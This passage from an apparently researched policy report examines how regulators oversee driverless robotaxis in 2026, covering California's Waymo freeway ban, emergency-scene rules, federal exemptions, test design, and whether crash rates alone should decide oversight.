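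Hogan expects companies to solve such problems "recall by recall". NHTSA told Bloomberg that it would keep using recalls and enforcement for individual incidents, while its planned competency standards would set broader expectations for how the cars drive.

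## State permits, federal exemptions and planned driving tests

A recall deals with a fault that has already appeared on the road. When a company needs a permit or an exemption to run its cars, the regulator can set conditions beforehand and tighten them within days, without first proving that the cars are defective. States hold most of this power. NHTSA has a similar power only over companies whose cars do not meet federal equipment standards.

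### California's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV cited two incidents, both described in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

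Waymo's recall filing gives different dates. It lists three closed-lane incidents on November 9, while Rivers says the traffic break came one day after three cars entered a construction zone. Either one account has a date wrong, or there were two groups of three cars, and the Burlingame group's incidents were among the eight Waymo counted up to November 6.

Without waiting for a collision, the DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and, in Potter's account, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The second claim is hard to accept because Waymo's own filing lists 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. The DMV also had reason to distrust a quick fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymos had made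 the same mistake in May, and that the new incidents came after that month's restrictions and corrective actions. Freeway service had restarted only in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The order became public on November 17, and Waymo announced that it had also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo's cars there run much the same software, and the company would have struggled to explain why they were safe on freeways in Phoenix but not in California.

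The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. To do that, Waymo will need results from freeway tests, which it can still run with a trained specialist in the car. Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that Waymo will have to prove that its cars can handle emergency scenes as well as construction zones. In a contested recall, by contrast, NHTSA would have to prove its case in court while the cars kept driving.

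The DMV has given no timeline for lifting the ban. At the end of November, Waymo's cars were still off freeways throughout the country.

### California's rules for emergency scenes

The DMV adopted new rules for driverless cars on April 28, 2026. A briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather. Narrow restrictions are useful because a regulator that can only suspend a whole permit may hesitate to act on a problem limited to one kind of road. Waymo's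 service on ordinary California streets continued during the freeway ban.

Before a company can deploy cars commercially, it must test them with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage. This is far too little driving to establish a crash rate. At the rate IIHS found, human drivers would average 0.2 police-reported crashes in 50,000 miles.

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its cars are safe. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case must cover the "safety of the intended function", the subject of ISO 21448, so companies should have to address functional insufficiencies, such as poor detection of smoke, before they carry paying passengers. The DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case. If a company later wants to change certain operating limits, it must update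 the case and generally test for another 25,000 miles.

A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, reviews how companies protect passengers. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in August, in connection with a larger service area and a new vehicle.

The rules on emergency response took effect a week before Morrison's letter, on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The table compares the main requirements with earlier failures.

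| California requirement | Earlier failure | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds | A San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold | An employee may answer but be unable to move the car |
| Direct cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message | Waymo's geofence in Austin went up slowly and was too small | Somebody at a busy scene has to request it |
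| Give crews access to a manual override and explain how to remove the car | Crews could not move stuck cars | A car without a steering wheel needs another method |
| Answer police notices of traffic violations | Many violations without a crash left no official record | An officer has to see the violation |
| Report immobilized cars and miles driven | Nobody could calculate how often cars got stuck | The totals may not show which stops delayed a crew |

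The two-minute limit appears to apply to how soon the company must instruct its cars, not how soon the cars must leave. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV defines an "avoidance area" as one that a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid for as long as the emergency official specifies. A car stuck behind fire engines could take much longer than two minutes to get out. An avoidance area also works better for a fire than for a traffic break like the one on Interstate 280, because a traffic break moves along the freeway with the patrol cars.

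Mullin's bill in Congress has the same 30-second and two-minute limits, so it would extend much of California's approach nationwide.

When police in California see a driverless car commit a moving violation, they can now send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman argued that a ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping a tally of violations might be enough to change its behavior. He added that the consequences are what matter. The DMV can restrict a company's permit, so repeated notices could hurt the company much more than fines would.

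The reporting requirements may be just as valuable. With data on both immobilizations and mileage, California could calculate how often each fleet's cars get stuck per million miles. NHTSA cannot do this with data from its Standing General Order, which covers neither.

The industry did not oppose the package as a whole. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes Jeff Farrah, who leads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcoming "a clear, workable path" to deployment. The same rules opened the state to driverless heavy trucks, which probably made the stricter parts easier for the industry to accept.

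### The lighter approach in Texas

For years, Texas let companies run driverless cars without state authorization. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, a company now needs that authorization for commercial driverless service. It gets this largely by certifying that its cars meet certain conditions, such as being able to obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. It must also supply a plan for emergency crews. Texas does not require a minimum number of test miles or a California-style safety case.

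The state, too, can take a fleet off the road by withdrawing its authorization if the cars endanger the public. But it starts with less information about how the cars perform and has to rely more on problems that occur on public roads.

Texas addressed traffic tickets for driverless cars before California did. Since 2017, it has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. The same legislation stops cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, so if Austin wants robotaxis to stay away from school buses in the morning, it has to persuade the company or the state.

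### Zoox's exemption and its operating conditions

NHTSA can attach conditions to a car's operation when a company asks for an exemption from a federal safety standard. Its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program covers research and demonstrations, and Zoox was operating under it when its car drove into a fire scene in June 2026. For commercial service, a company needs an exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. A company can apply on several grounds, and Zoox argued that its car is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. An exemption on that ground can last two years and cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

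Zoox's exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. NHTSA (2026) exempted the car from parts of eight standards, covering windshield defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. None of these standards concerns how well the car drives itself, but NHTSA added an "enhanced oversight condition", under which it issues operational authorizations and can update them as Zoox's driving system matures.

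Morrison explained that an authorization sets specific operating conditions, can vary between environments, and is more flexible than an ordinary approval. NHTSA could presumably use an authorization to keep Zoox off a type of road until the company had fixed a problem there, much as California used Waymo's permit. As a result, a company has to accept federal supervision of its driving if it wants to leave out windshield wipers, but not if it installs them.

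The published conditions contain little about emergency crews. Zoox has to report inappropriate stops on the road as well as crashes, which should alert NHTSA to many blocked ambulances. NHTSA's summary of the exemption does not mention a performance requirement for emergency scenes. With its application, Zoox submitted a law enforcement interaction plan, an emergency response guide, a rescue sheet and training material for first responders. Documents like these explain how crews should handle the car but do not require the car to keep out of their way.

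Waymo's cars have ordinary controls and meet the federal standards, so the company doesn't need an exemption and NHTSA can't impose these conditions on it. Tesla avoided the exemption process by certifying the Cybercab itself. The cap gave it another reason to do so, because an exemption would have limited Tesla to 2,500 Cybercabs a year nationwide, and it had registered 1,107 in Texas alone by late November 2026.

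NHTSA's deregulation may reduce this power further. Morrison has proposed changing the standards on defrosting, wipers and brakes for driverless cars, and plans to change those on lamps and mirrors. Zoox's exemption covers these five standards and three others. If NHTSA eventually changed the other three too, a company with a similar car could certify that it meets the standards and start operating, without having to comply with the terms of an authorization.

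Few companies currently use the Part 555 route. Morrison mentioned one new application, from Robomart, for a slow delivery vehicle that carries no people. NHTSA has changed the rules so that an exemption can cover cars built before it was granted, which lets companies move their demonstration cars into commercial service.

### Voluntary guidance on emergency crews

NHTSA is writing new guidance for companies that need no exemption, to replace its 2017 document, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. It plans to publish draft chapters one at a time, take comments for a year, and then combine the chapters. Morrison listed the main topics as interactions with emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance, protection in a crash, and the car's behavior after a crash.

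The chapter on emergency responders could supply much of what the July letter left out. It could recommend how quickly a car should clear a lane, how long it should wait before asking a remote employee for help, and how a crew should move a car with no steering wheel.

But the guidance is voluntary, and the 2017 document is a discouraging precedent. It advised developers that their systems should handle emergency vehicles and police directing traffic by hand, yet nine years later Waymo recalled its whole fleet over police hand signals. New guidance would have more effect if states made following it a condition of their permits.

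### Behavioral competencies and ASCEND

A binding federal standard would apply to Waymo and Tesla as well as Zoox. NHTSA wants to base it on behavioral competencies, which are defined driving tasks such as yielding to a fire engine, and plans to set metrics and a method of assessment for each one. Creating legally valid tests is much harder than recommending a list of competencies, as NHTSA did in 2016. That list came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and had 28 competencies, including following a police officer who is directing traffic.

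The law strictly requires standards to be objective. In 1972, a federal appeals court rejected part of NHTSA's rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The court expected a test to give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and to rely on instruments instead of opinions. Morrison told Bloomberg News that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. So NHTSA cannot simply have an examiner ride along and judge the driving, as states do with new human drivers.

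NHTSA is setting up a consortium with SAE International, called ASCEND (Advancing America's Safety and Competitiveness for the Evolution of National Deployments), to develop the tests. Fischer describes it as a three-year, $5 million partnership. Its top priority is driving competency, and Morrison wants competency standards within the first year, or by about July 2027. NHTSA has also invited companies to its test center in Ohio to help develop the tests.

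NHTSA aims to finish the binding requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That would leave the agency roughly 18 months after ASCEND's first deadline to propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version. This schedule looks optimistic, since a standard usually takes seven years from research to completion.

NHTSA can hardly design the tests without the companies, which have the driving data and the engineers. But the companies will also have to pass the tests, so they have an interest in keeping the requirements modest. Fire and police departments would help balance that interest, because they know what a crew needs from a car in the first minutes of an emergency.

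### What a fire-scene test would have to specify

Suppose NHTSA wanted to test a car on a scene like the 2023 fire on Howard Street in San Francisco, with a fire engine in the road, a hose across a lane, some smoke and no cones. The table lists what the test procedure would have to specify.

| Element | What to specify | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Lane widths, parked cars, driveways and side streets | The best response on a wide street may be impossible on a narrow one |
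| Fire engine | Its size, position, angle and flashing lights | Departments use different vehicles and light patterns |
| Smoke | How much light passes through it over a set distance | Outdoors, wind can change this within seconds |
| People | The clothing, positions and movements of mannequins | Real firefighters react to what the car does |
| Approach | The car's starting point, speed and destination | The system chooses its own route and may refuse to drive on an unmapped test track |
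| Remote assistance | Whether the car may ask for help, and how long help may take | The result may depend on the employee |
| Passing result | Distance from people and hoses, space left for other vehicles, and time allowed | Several different responses may be acceptable |

Test designers could handle the last difficulty by measuring the outcome instead of prescribing a maneuver. For example, the car might pass if it never touched the hose, stayed at least 10 feet from every mannequin and left a lane wide enough for an ambulance within 30 seconds. It could do this by pulling over, reversing or turning into a side street. These numbers are illustrative, and choosing real ones would require weighing an ambulance's delay against the danger to a firefighter standing in the road.

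The test would also have to continue for some time after the car stopped. Some Cruise cars in San Francisco stopped at fire hoses or cones and then drove on, and they would have passed a test that ended when they stopped.

Testing an ADS also takes many more runs than testing brakes. A car's stopping distance varies little between attempts, so a few runs measure it well, but an ADS may handle a scene correctly 50 times and fail on the next attempt because the smoke drifted differently. By the rule used earlier for deaths per mile, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than 1% of the time, and about 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts.

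Staging 30,000 fires on a test track would be impractical. Simulation could provide that many, but NHTSA would have to show that simulated smoke affects the car's software the same way real smoke does. How closely the two match might also differ between companies, because their cars use different sensors.

Companies could also tune their software to a fixed, published scene. Varying the scene at random would make this harder, but manufacturers might not know in advance whether their cars comply. One compromise is to publish a range of conditions and require the car to pass anywhere within it. NHTSA took this approach in its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which sets ranges of speeds for tests with dummy vehicles and pedestrians. A fire scene has many more features to vary, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

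NHTSA could start with smaller tests, such as whether a car stays stopped at a hose or obeys a mechanical figure giving standard hand signals. These would be easier to repeat and would still catch some of the failures crews have reported. But a car could pass each test and still fail in a scene that combined them. The results would also apply only to the software NHTSA tested. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a routine update, so a company would need to repeat the tests whenever an update might affect the results.

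### How federal law could override state permits

A federal driving standard might limit what states can require, because state standards for the same aspect of performance would have to match it. If a federal test gave cars 30 seconds to clear a lane, California probably could not insist on 15. The state's hotline requirement seems less open to legal challenge because it concerns the company's staff, not the vehicle's performance. Its geofencing rule is more open to challenge because the car itself has to be able to carry out the instruction. Courts would have to decide whether a freeway ban based on actual incidents counts as a vehicle standard.

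The pilot program that Duffy requested from Congress in July could affect states sooner. Depending on the wording, a company in the program might be able to keep its cars on freeways after a state told it to stop. If Congress also raised the cap on exemptions, as Duffy wants, Part 555 could attract more companies and bring them under NHTSA's operational authorizations.

Fischer thought Congress could make such changes when it renewed the federal surface transportation law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026. By July, a House committee had advanced a renewal bill with a framework for driverless commercial vehicles, and Fischer suggested that Congress could add rules on emergency response. If Congress overrode state permits before NHTSA had a driving standard, a company whose cars met the equipment standards might face no binding test of their driving, and regulators would have to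 rely mainly on recalls.

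## Should crash rates decide how driverless cars are overseen?

The incidents that led California to take Waymo off its freeways had injured nobody, and Waymo's cars were still crashing far less often than human drivers. A regulator that went by crash rates alone would have left them on the freeway. People disagree over whether a fleet that crashes less than people do should also have to drive properly around ambulances, school buses and road crews, and whether regulators should restrict it when it doesn't.

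### The cost of waiting

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes an essay in which the surgeon Jonathan Slotkin compares robotaxis to a successful drug trial. Researchers stop a trial early if a treatment works so well that continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. Crashes kill more than 39,000 Americans a year and send 10,000 people a day to emergency rooms, so Slotkin sees a "public health imperative" to expand driverless cars quickly. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) adds that people slow this expansion because they wrongly believe they drive better than average. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the human rate, and Waymo's later figures are even better.

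The comparison with a drug trial explains the urgency well, but it also suggests looking beyond the main result. Doctors keep watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale, and a robotaxi blocking an ambulance is a kind of side effect. Such an effect would rarely justify withdrawing a good drug, but the manufacturer would have to report it and warn people. Unlike a drug, a robotaxi's software also keeps changing after the trial.

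The best-known numbers behind the argument that caution leads to more deaths come from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organization. They modeled 500 possible futures, varying how fast driverless cars improve, how fast people adopt them and how much people drive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000. Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers examined, and in the near term in most of them.

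Part of the gain comes from assuming that cars improve faster when they drive more. But the cars become nearly perfect in 2035 in the first scenario and arrive nearly perfect in 2040 in the second, only five years later. Most of the extra lives saved therefore seem to come from people switching to safer cars sooner. That part of the argument is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on how the software learns.

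Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report, which went through peer review.

The report is much better evidence against a 20-year ban than against the measures regulators are considering now. If a regulator took Waymo's whole fleet off the road for a month and people drove the same 17 million miles instead, there would be about three more crashes with a serious injury, based on Waymo's own figures. At the national death rate, there would be at most 0.2 more deaths, even if the robotaxis never killed anyone. This harm matters, and it would be ten times as large for a fleet ten times as large. But it is small enough that a short suspension could be worthwhile if it prevented one very bad crash. A ban limited to freeways would do less harm,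 and a requirement to answer the phone within 30 seconds wouldn't take any cars off the road.

Kalra also worried that a public backlash after a crash, even one involving a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would have. Kalra thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Cruise's collapse after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian suggests that the concern about backlash was reasonable. It also gives people who care only about total deaths a reason to support strict oversight of rare, shocking failures.

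### Reacting to the worst stories

A video of a robotaxi beside a burning building gets more attention than a thousand prevented crashes. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that people will judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. He is probably right about the public, but a regulator that worked this way would spend its time on whatever had been in the news. People who avoided robotaxis because of such a video would keep driving themselves, and some of them would crash.

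Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* suggests asking how often a failure happens, how quickly the company fixes it, and how often human drivers do the same thing. These are good questions to ask before imposing a restriction. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that glitches with self-driving cars were common but accidents were rare, so most glitches probably did little harm. Human drivers also block ambulances, so a city that bans robotaxis for blocking them may end up with more human drivers who cause the same problem.

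Nobody can yet answer the first and third questions for emergency scenes. If regulators had to wait for a fair comparison before acting, the companies, which hold the driving logs, would have little reason to help produce one.

On the second question, acting on a single incident is justified more often than Skeptic implies. A vivid incident can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares, and the company may be able to correct it within days. Waymo restricted its cars on the day one of them drove into floodwater. It lost some trips, but the restriction didn't noticeably slow the spread of safer cars. Overreaction is a greater danger when a regulator shuts down a whole service over a problem that occurs only on freeways or only in smoke.

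### Averages and the people who bear the risk

A common standard in the industry is "positive risk balance", which means that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that this isn't enough, and that a system is acceptably safe only if it satisfies a set of "safety constraints". One constraint might limit total harm, but others could limit the harm to particular groups or forbid certain behavior.

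In one hypothetical example, a technology halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 people killed had been pedestrians, those 100 deaths would fall to 50, but 40 of the dead would be pedestrians. People inside cars would get most of the benefit, and pedestrians would have good reason to object.

Waymo's published figures are a good answer to this example, because its injury crashes fall by more for pedestrians than for all road users together. But the figures can't show whether risk has moved to people waiting for an ambulance, since the crash data doesn't include them.

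Koopman and Widen also note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. This is weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks, because the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. Robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if companies spread their cars evenly over the city, though the reason makes little difference to a resident waiting for an ambulance.

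Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce the benefits of the technology and possibly even its net safety. They give the example of a car that rolls slowly through stop signs when the intersection is clear. Even if research showed that this prevented rear-end collisions, many people would still refuse to let a company program its cars to break the law, and the company could be liable if a car failed to detect a pedestrian. Refusing is defensible, but whoever requires full stops should admit that the rule might cause some injuries.

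A human driver with a clean 20-year record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, and it would be strange to excuse a company for the same violation because its cars drive well elsewhere. Similarly, Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA has not usually treated a vehicle's overall safety as deciding whether it has a defect.

Constraints on driverless cars have to be more specific than a general ban on breaking traffic laws. Everyone breaks those laws a little, and sometimes they should. A driver may have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, and punishing every violation equally would lead cars to stay in their lane and block the ambulance. Koopman and Widen, for example, suggest requiring a car to pull out of the travel lane when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever the software's estimate of the collision risk.

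### Harm without contact

In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurized water. A fire official told the city that this compromised firefighters' tactics and safety, according to the Austin Chronicle. Another fire official, in a recording obtained by WIRED, called the cars "a safety issue for our crews as well as the victims". These officials have firsthand experience of the problem, but they mostly see the calls on which something went wrong, not the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

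Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, take a wider view. Both led safety work at Lyft, the ride-hailing company. They accept that robotaxis are winning on "road safety", which concerns how the car moves, but think companies have neglected "community safety", which concerns the people a ride affects. They describe four kinds of failure:

- Cars get in the way of emergency crews.
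- Passengers who can't look after themselves have no driver to help them. Waymo called 911 about 99 times in its first nine months in Austin for people who had passed out or couldn't get out.
- Passengers can be trapped in a stopped car when the street outside is flooding or somebody is threatening them.
- Streets lose drivers who might notice a crime or help someone walking home at night.

Their first point is strong. The 911 calls are harder to interpret because they also show that Waymo noticed something was wrong and got help, and there is no comparable figure for taxis. The last point is mostly speculative. Human drivers can also assault passengers, and Yarin and Anand acknowledge that many riders, especially women, feel safer without a driver. NHTSA would also struggle to regulate most of the problems on this list, because problems such as a drunk passenger asleep in the back seat are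 not defects in the car.

A fleet's shared software can also cause a kind of harm that averages don't show. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day. If a shared fault instead stalls all 1,000 together once every 1,000 days, the average is the same, but on that day ambulances can't get through. San Francisco's power outage was much closer to the second case. Koopman and Widen want the definition of risk to include such correlated losses.

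A single correction can also reach every car, but it helps most if someone finds the fault early. Crash rates help people find it only if the fault causes crashes.

### Putting a delayed ambulance on the same scale as a crash

We can compare interference with crashes by converting both into deaths per mile:

deaths per million miles = *E* × *s* × *t* × *r*

*E* is the number of times per million miles that a robotaxi delays an emergency crew, and *s* is the share of those delays in which minutes matter. *t* is the number of minutes lost, and *r* is the added risk of death per minute lost.

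The medical evidence on *r* varies with the emergency. *Association between prehospital time and outcome of trauma patients*, a study of 24,365 injured people in four Asian countries, found no link between a response 10 minutes longer and death within 30 days (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.06). Crews may reach the most badly injured people fastest, which could hide some of the harm from delay, but the result doesn't support the idea that every minute matters for every patient.

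Heart attacks are different. According to *Travel time to emergency care not by geographic time*, a South Korean study, patients 31 to 40 minutes from emergency care had 15% higher odds of dying than patients within 30 minutes. Assuming 10% of the closer patients die, the longer journey adds about 1.3 deaths per 100 patients, or 0.13 percentage points per minute if spread over 10 minutes. This rate may be too high, because the two groups' average travel times probably differed by more than 10 minutes. But *The Tradeoff between Travel Time from Home to Hospital* also found that travel time strongly affected heart attack deaths, even among patients whom hospitals treated promptly.

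Neither figure fits cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and a patient can die within minutes. The calculation assumes 7 percentage points per minute for these cases, based on a common rule of thumb for untreated patients.

The low value for *E* is 0.1 per million miles. Live in the Future, a small website, counted at least 10 documented incidents in the first half of 2026, when Waymo drove an estimated 104 million miles. Some of these may not have delayed a crew, and many other incidents probably went unrecorded. The high value is based on the same website's figure of 50,000 encounters with emergency vehicles a week in California, over roughly 2 million miles. Assuming one encounter in 10,000 goes wrong, *E* is 2.5. Both values are rough, and the table also assumes that each incident causes a five-minute delay.

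| Patient | Share of delayed calls (assumed) | Added risk of death per minute | Deaths per 100 million miles if *E* = 0.1 | Deaths per 100 million miles if *E* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 10% | 0.13 points (Korean study and an assumed 10% death rate) | 0.007 | 0.16 |
| Cardiac arrest | 1% | 7 points (assumed) | 0.035 | 0.88 |
| Both | 11% | | 0.04 | 1.04 |

A fleet with half the national rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles would save about 0.6 lives over that distance. Delays would cancel about 7% of that benefit at the low rate of interference and more than all of it at the high rate.

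The answer therefore depends mainly on how often the cars delay an emergency crew, which is unknown. The cardiac arrest figures matter too, because without them even the high rate of interference cancels only about a quarter of the benefit. Dispatch records and the companies' logs could replace most of these assumptions with measurements.

The true figure is probably nearer the low end. At the high rate, Waymo would have delayed crews about 680 times in its first 271 million miles and caused nearly three deaths. Nobody has publicly identified such a death, although one that followed a late ambulance could easily look like any other death from a heart attack. Many delays last much less than five minutes, and a fair calculation would subtract the delays that human drivers would have caused over the same miles. But the table leaves out fires and the much longer delays that could occur in a citywide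 outage.

If this is roughly right, supporters of crash rates can reasonably say that the overall benefit outweighs the harm from interference, but that doesn't mean regulators should tolerate the interference. If Waymo can prevent a death by answering its hotline or changing a rule in its software, the lives its cars save elsewhere don't justify failing to do so.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.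 The company said this demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its technology.

If the model is right, the difference mattered to the child, since a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the model starts when the child becomes visible. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have slowed down before then, on seeing children, a crossing guard and cars stopped in the road outside a school. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* identifies the same disagreement about the benchmark. Waymo compares its car with a driver who reacts quickly, while Koopman compares it with one who anticipates trouble.

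NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives details useful for both comparisons. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and driven north at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign on the other side of the street and ran out in front of the car. The car was well below the 25 mph limit of the school zone where the collision happened, but an adjacent school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

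Those two miles per hour could matter because, at constant deceleration, braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped just before the point of impact. This is only a rough estimate, because a slower car would have been somewhere else when the child ran out, and she was moving too. Still, driving slightly slower beforehand could have helped more than reacting faster.

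That doesn't prove the car was driving badly. Many careful drivers might go 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, and Koopman offers no measurements showing that they would go slower. Recording how fast drivers pass that school at drop-off time would test his argument much better than intuition. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). The video could show what the child was doing before she came into the open and what a careful driver might have noticed.

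NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, five days after the collision. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. The agency planned to examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. California's DMV and highway patrol had also met with Waymo to review the incident, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

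These questions have little to do with Waymo's crash rate, in which the collision counts as one injury crash whether 17 mph was sensible or reckless. If investigators find that the software gives too little weight to children around schools, Waymo could correct it before a car hits another child. If they find that the car drove as carefully as a good human driver would have, Waymo's claim about its faster braking becomes much more persuasive.

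### What to measure besides crashes

Regulators who want more than crash rates need something else to count. Yarin and Anand argue that companies must first agree on names for the harms, because nobody can show improvement on a harm that hasn't been defined. For example, one company might count every stop in front of a fire engine as interference, while another counts only the stops that a firefighter complains about.

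Crash figures already have this problem. Koopman points out in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that "no fatal crashes" and "no at-fault fatal crashes" are very different claims. Similarly, a company would have a much better record if it could leave out incidents in which its cars blocked an ambulance whenever a double-parked car was partly responsible.

The table compares five possible measures. A company could improve its score on each without making its cars safer, and a score could mislead the public even if the company did not manipulate it.

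| Measure | What it would reveal | How a company could game it | How people could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference events per million miles | How often cars get in the way of crews | Drive more freeway miles, or define interference narrowly | A city where crews report carefully looks worse than one where they don't |
| Traffic violations per million miles | Dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash | Program cars to follow rules rigidly even when an ambulance needs room | More cameras or police officers produce more recorded violations |
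| Time to clear a scene | How long a stuck car holds people up | Start the clock when the company answers the phone | A short time may mean that a police officer moved the car |
| Delay in remote assistance | Whether enough staff are available | Make cars ask for help less often, or make staff answer too quickly | A good average can hide a disastrous night |
| Near misses per million miles | Danger before anyone gets hurt | Set a very strict definition of "near" | A car with better sensors may record more of them |

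Interference per mile is the most useful addition because it is the number missing from the ambulance calculation. But adding easy miles lowers the rate. A fleet with 10 incidents in 5 million city miles has a rate of 2 per million. If it adds 5 million trouble-free freeway miles, the rate falls to 1, although the cars are no better at handling a fire. Dividing by encounters with emergency vehicles avoids this, but it gives companies an incentive to count every distant siren as an encounter they handled well. Publishing both rates, with separate figures for city streets, would make either distortion easier to see.

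The time taken to clear a scene is the best indicator of harm to a patient. Regulators should record the longest delays as well as the typical ones. Nine delays of one minute and one of 40 minutes have a median of one minute, even though one ambulance was held up for 40. Regulators should also record who moved the car. San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the city's responders were doing too much of this work, according to SFCTA.

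Remote assistance is probably the measure on which a company could most easily improve its score while performing worse. In the Austin school bus case, the employee gave the wrong answer. A company under pressure to cut waiting times could get more wrong answers. It could also let its cars decide for themselves more often, including whether to drive over a fire hose. Regulators would need to look at errors as well as delays, and at the busiest hours separately from the average.

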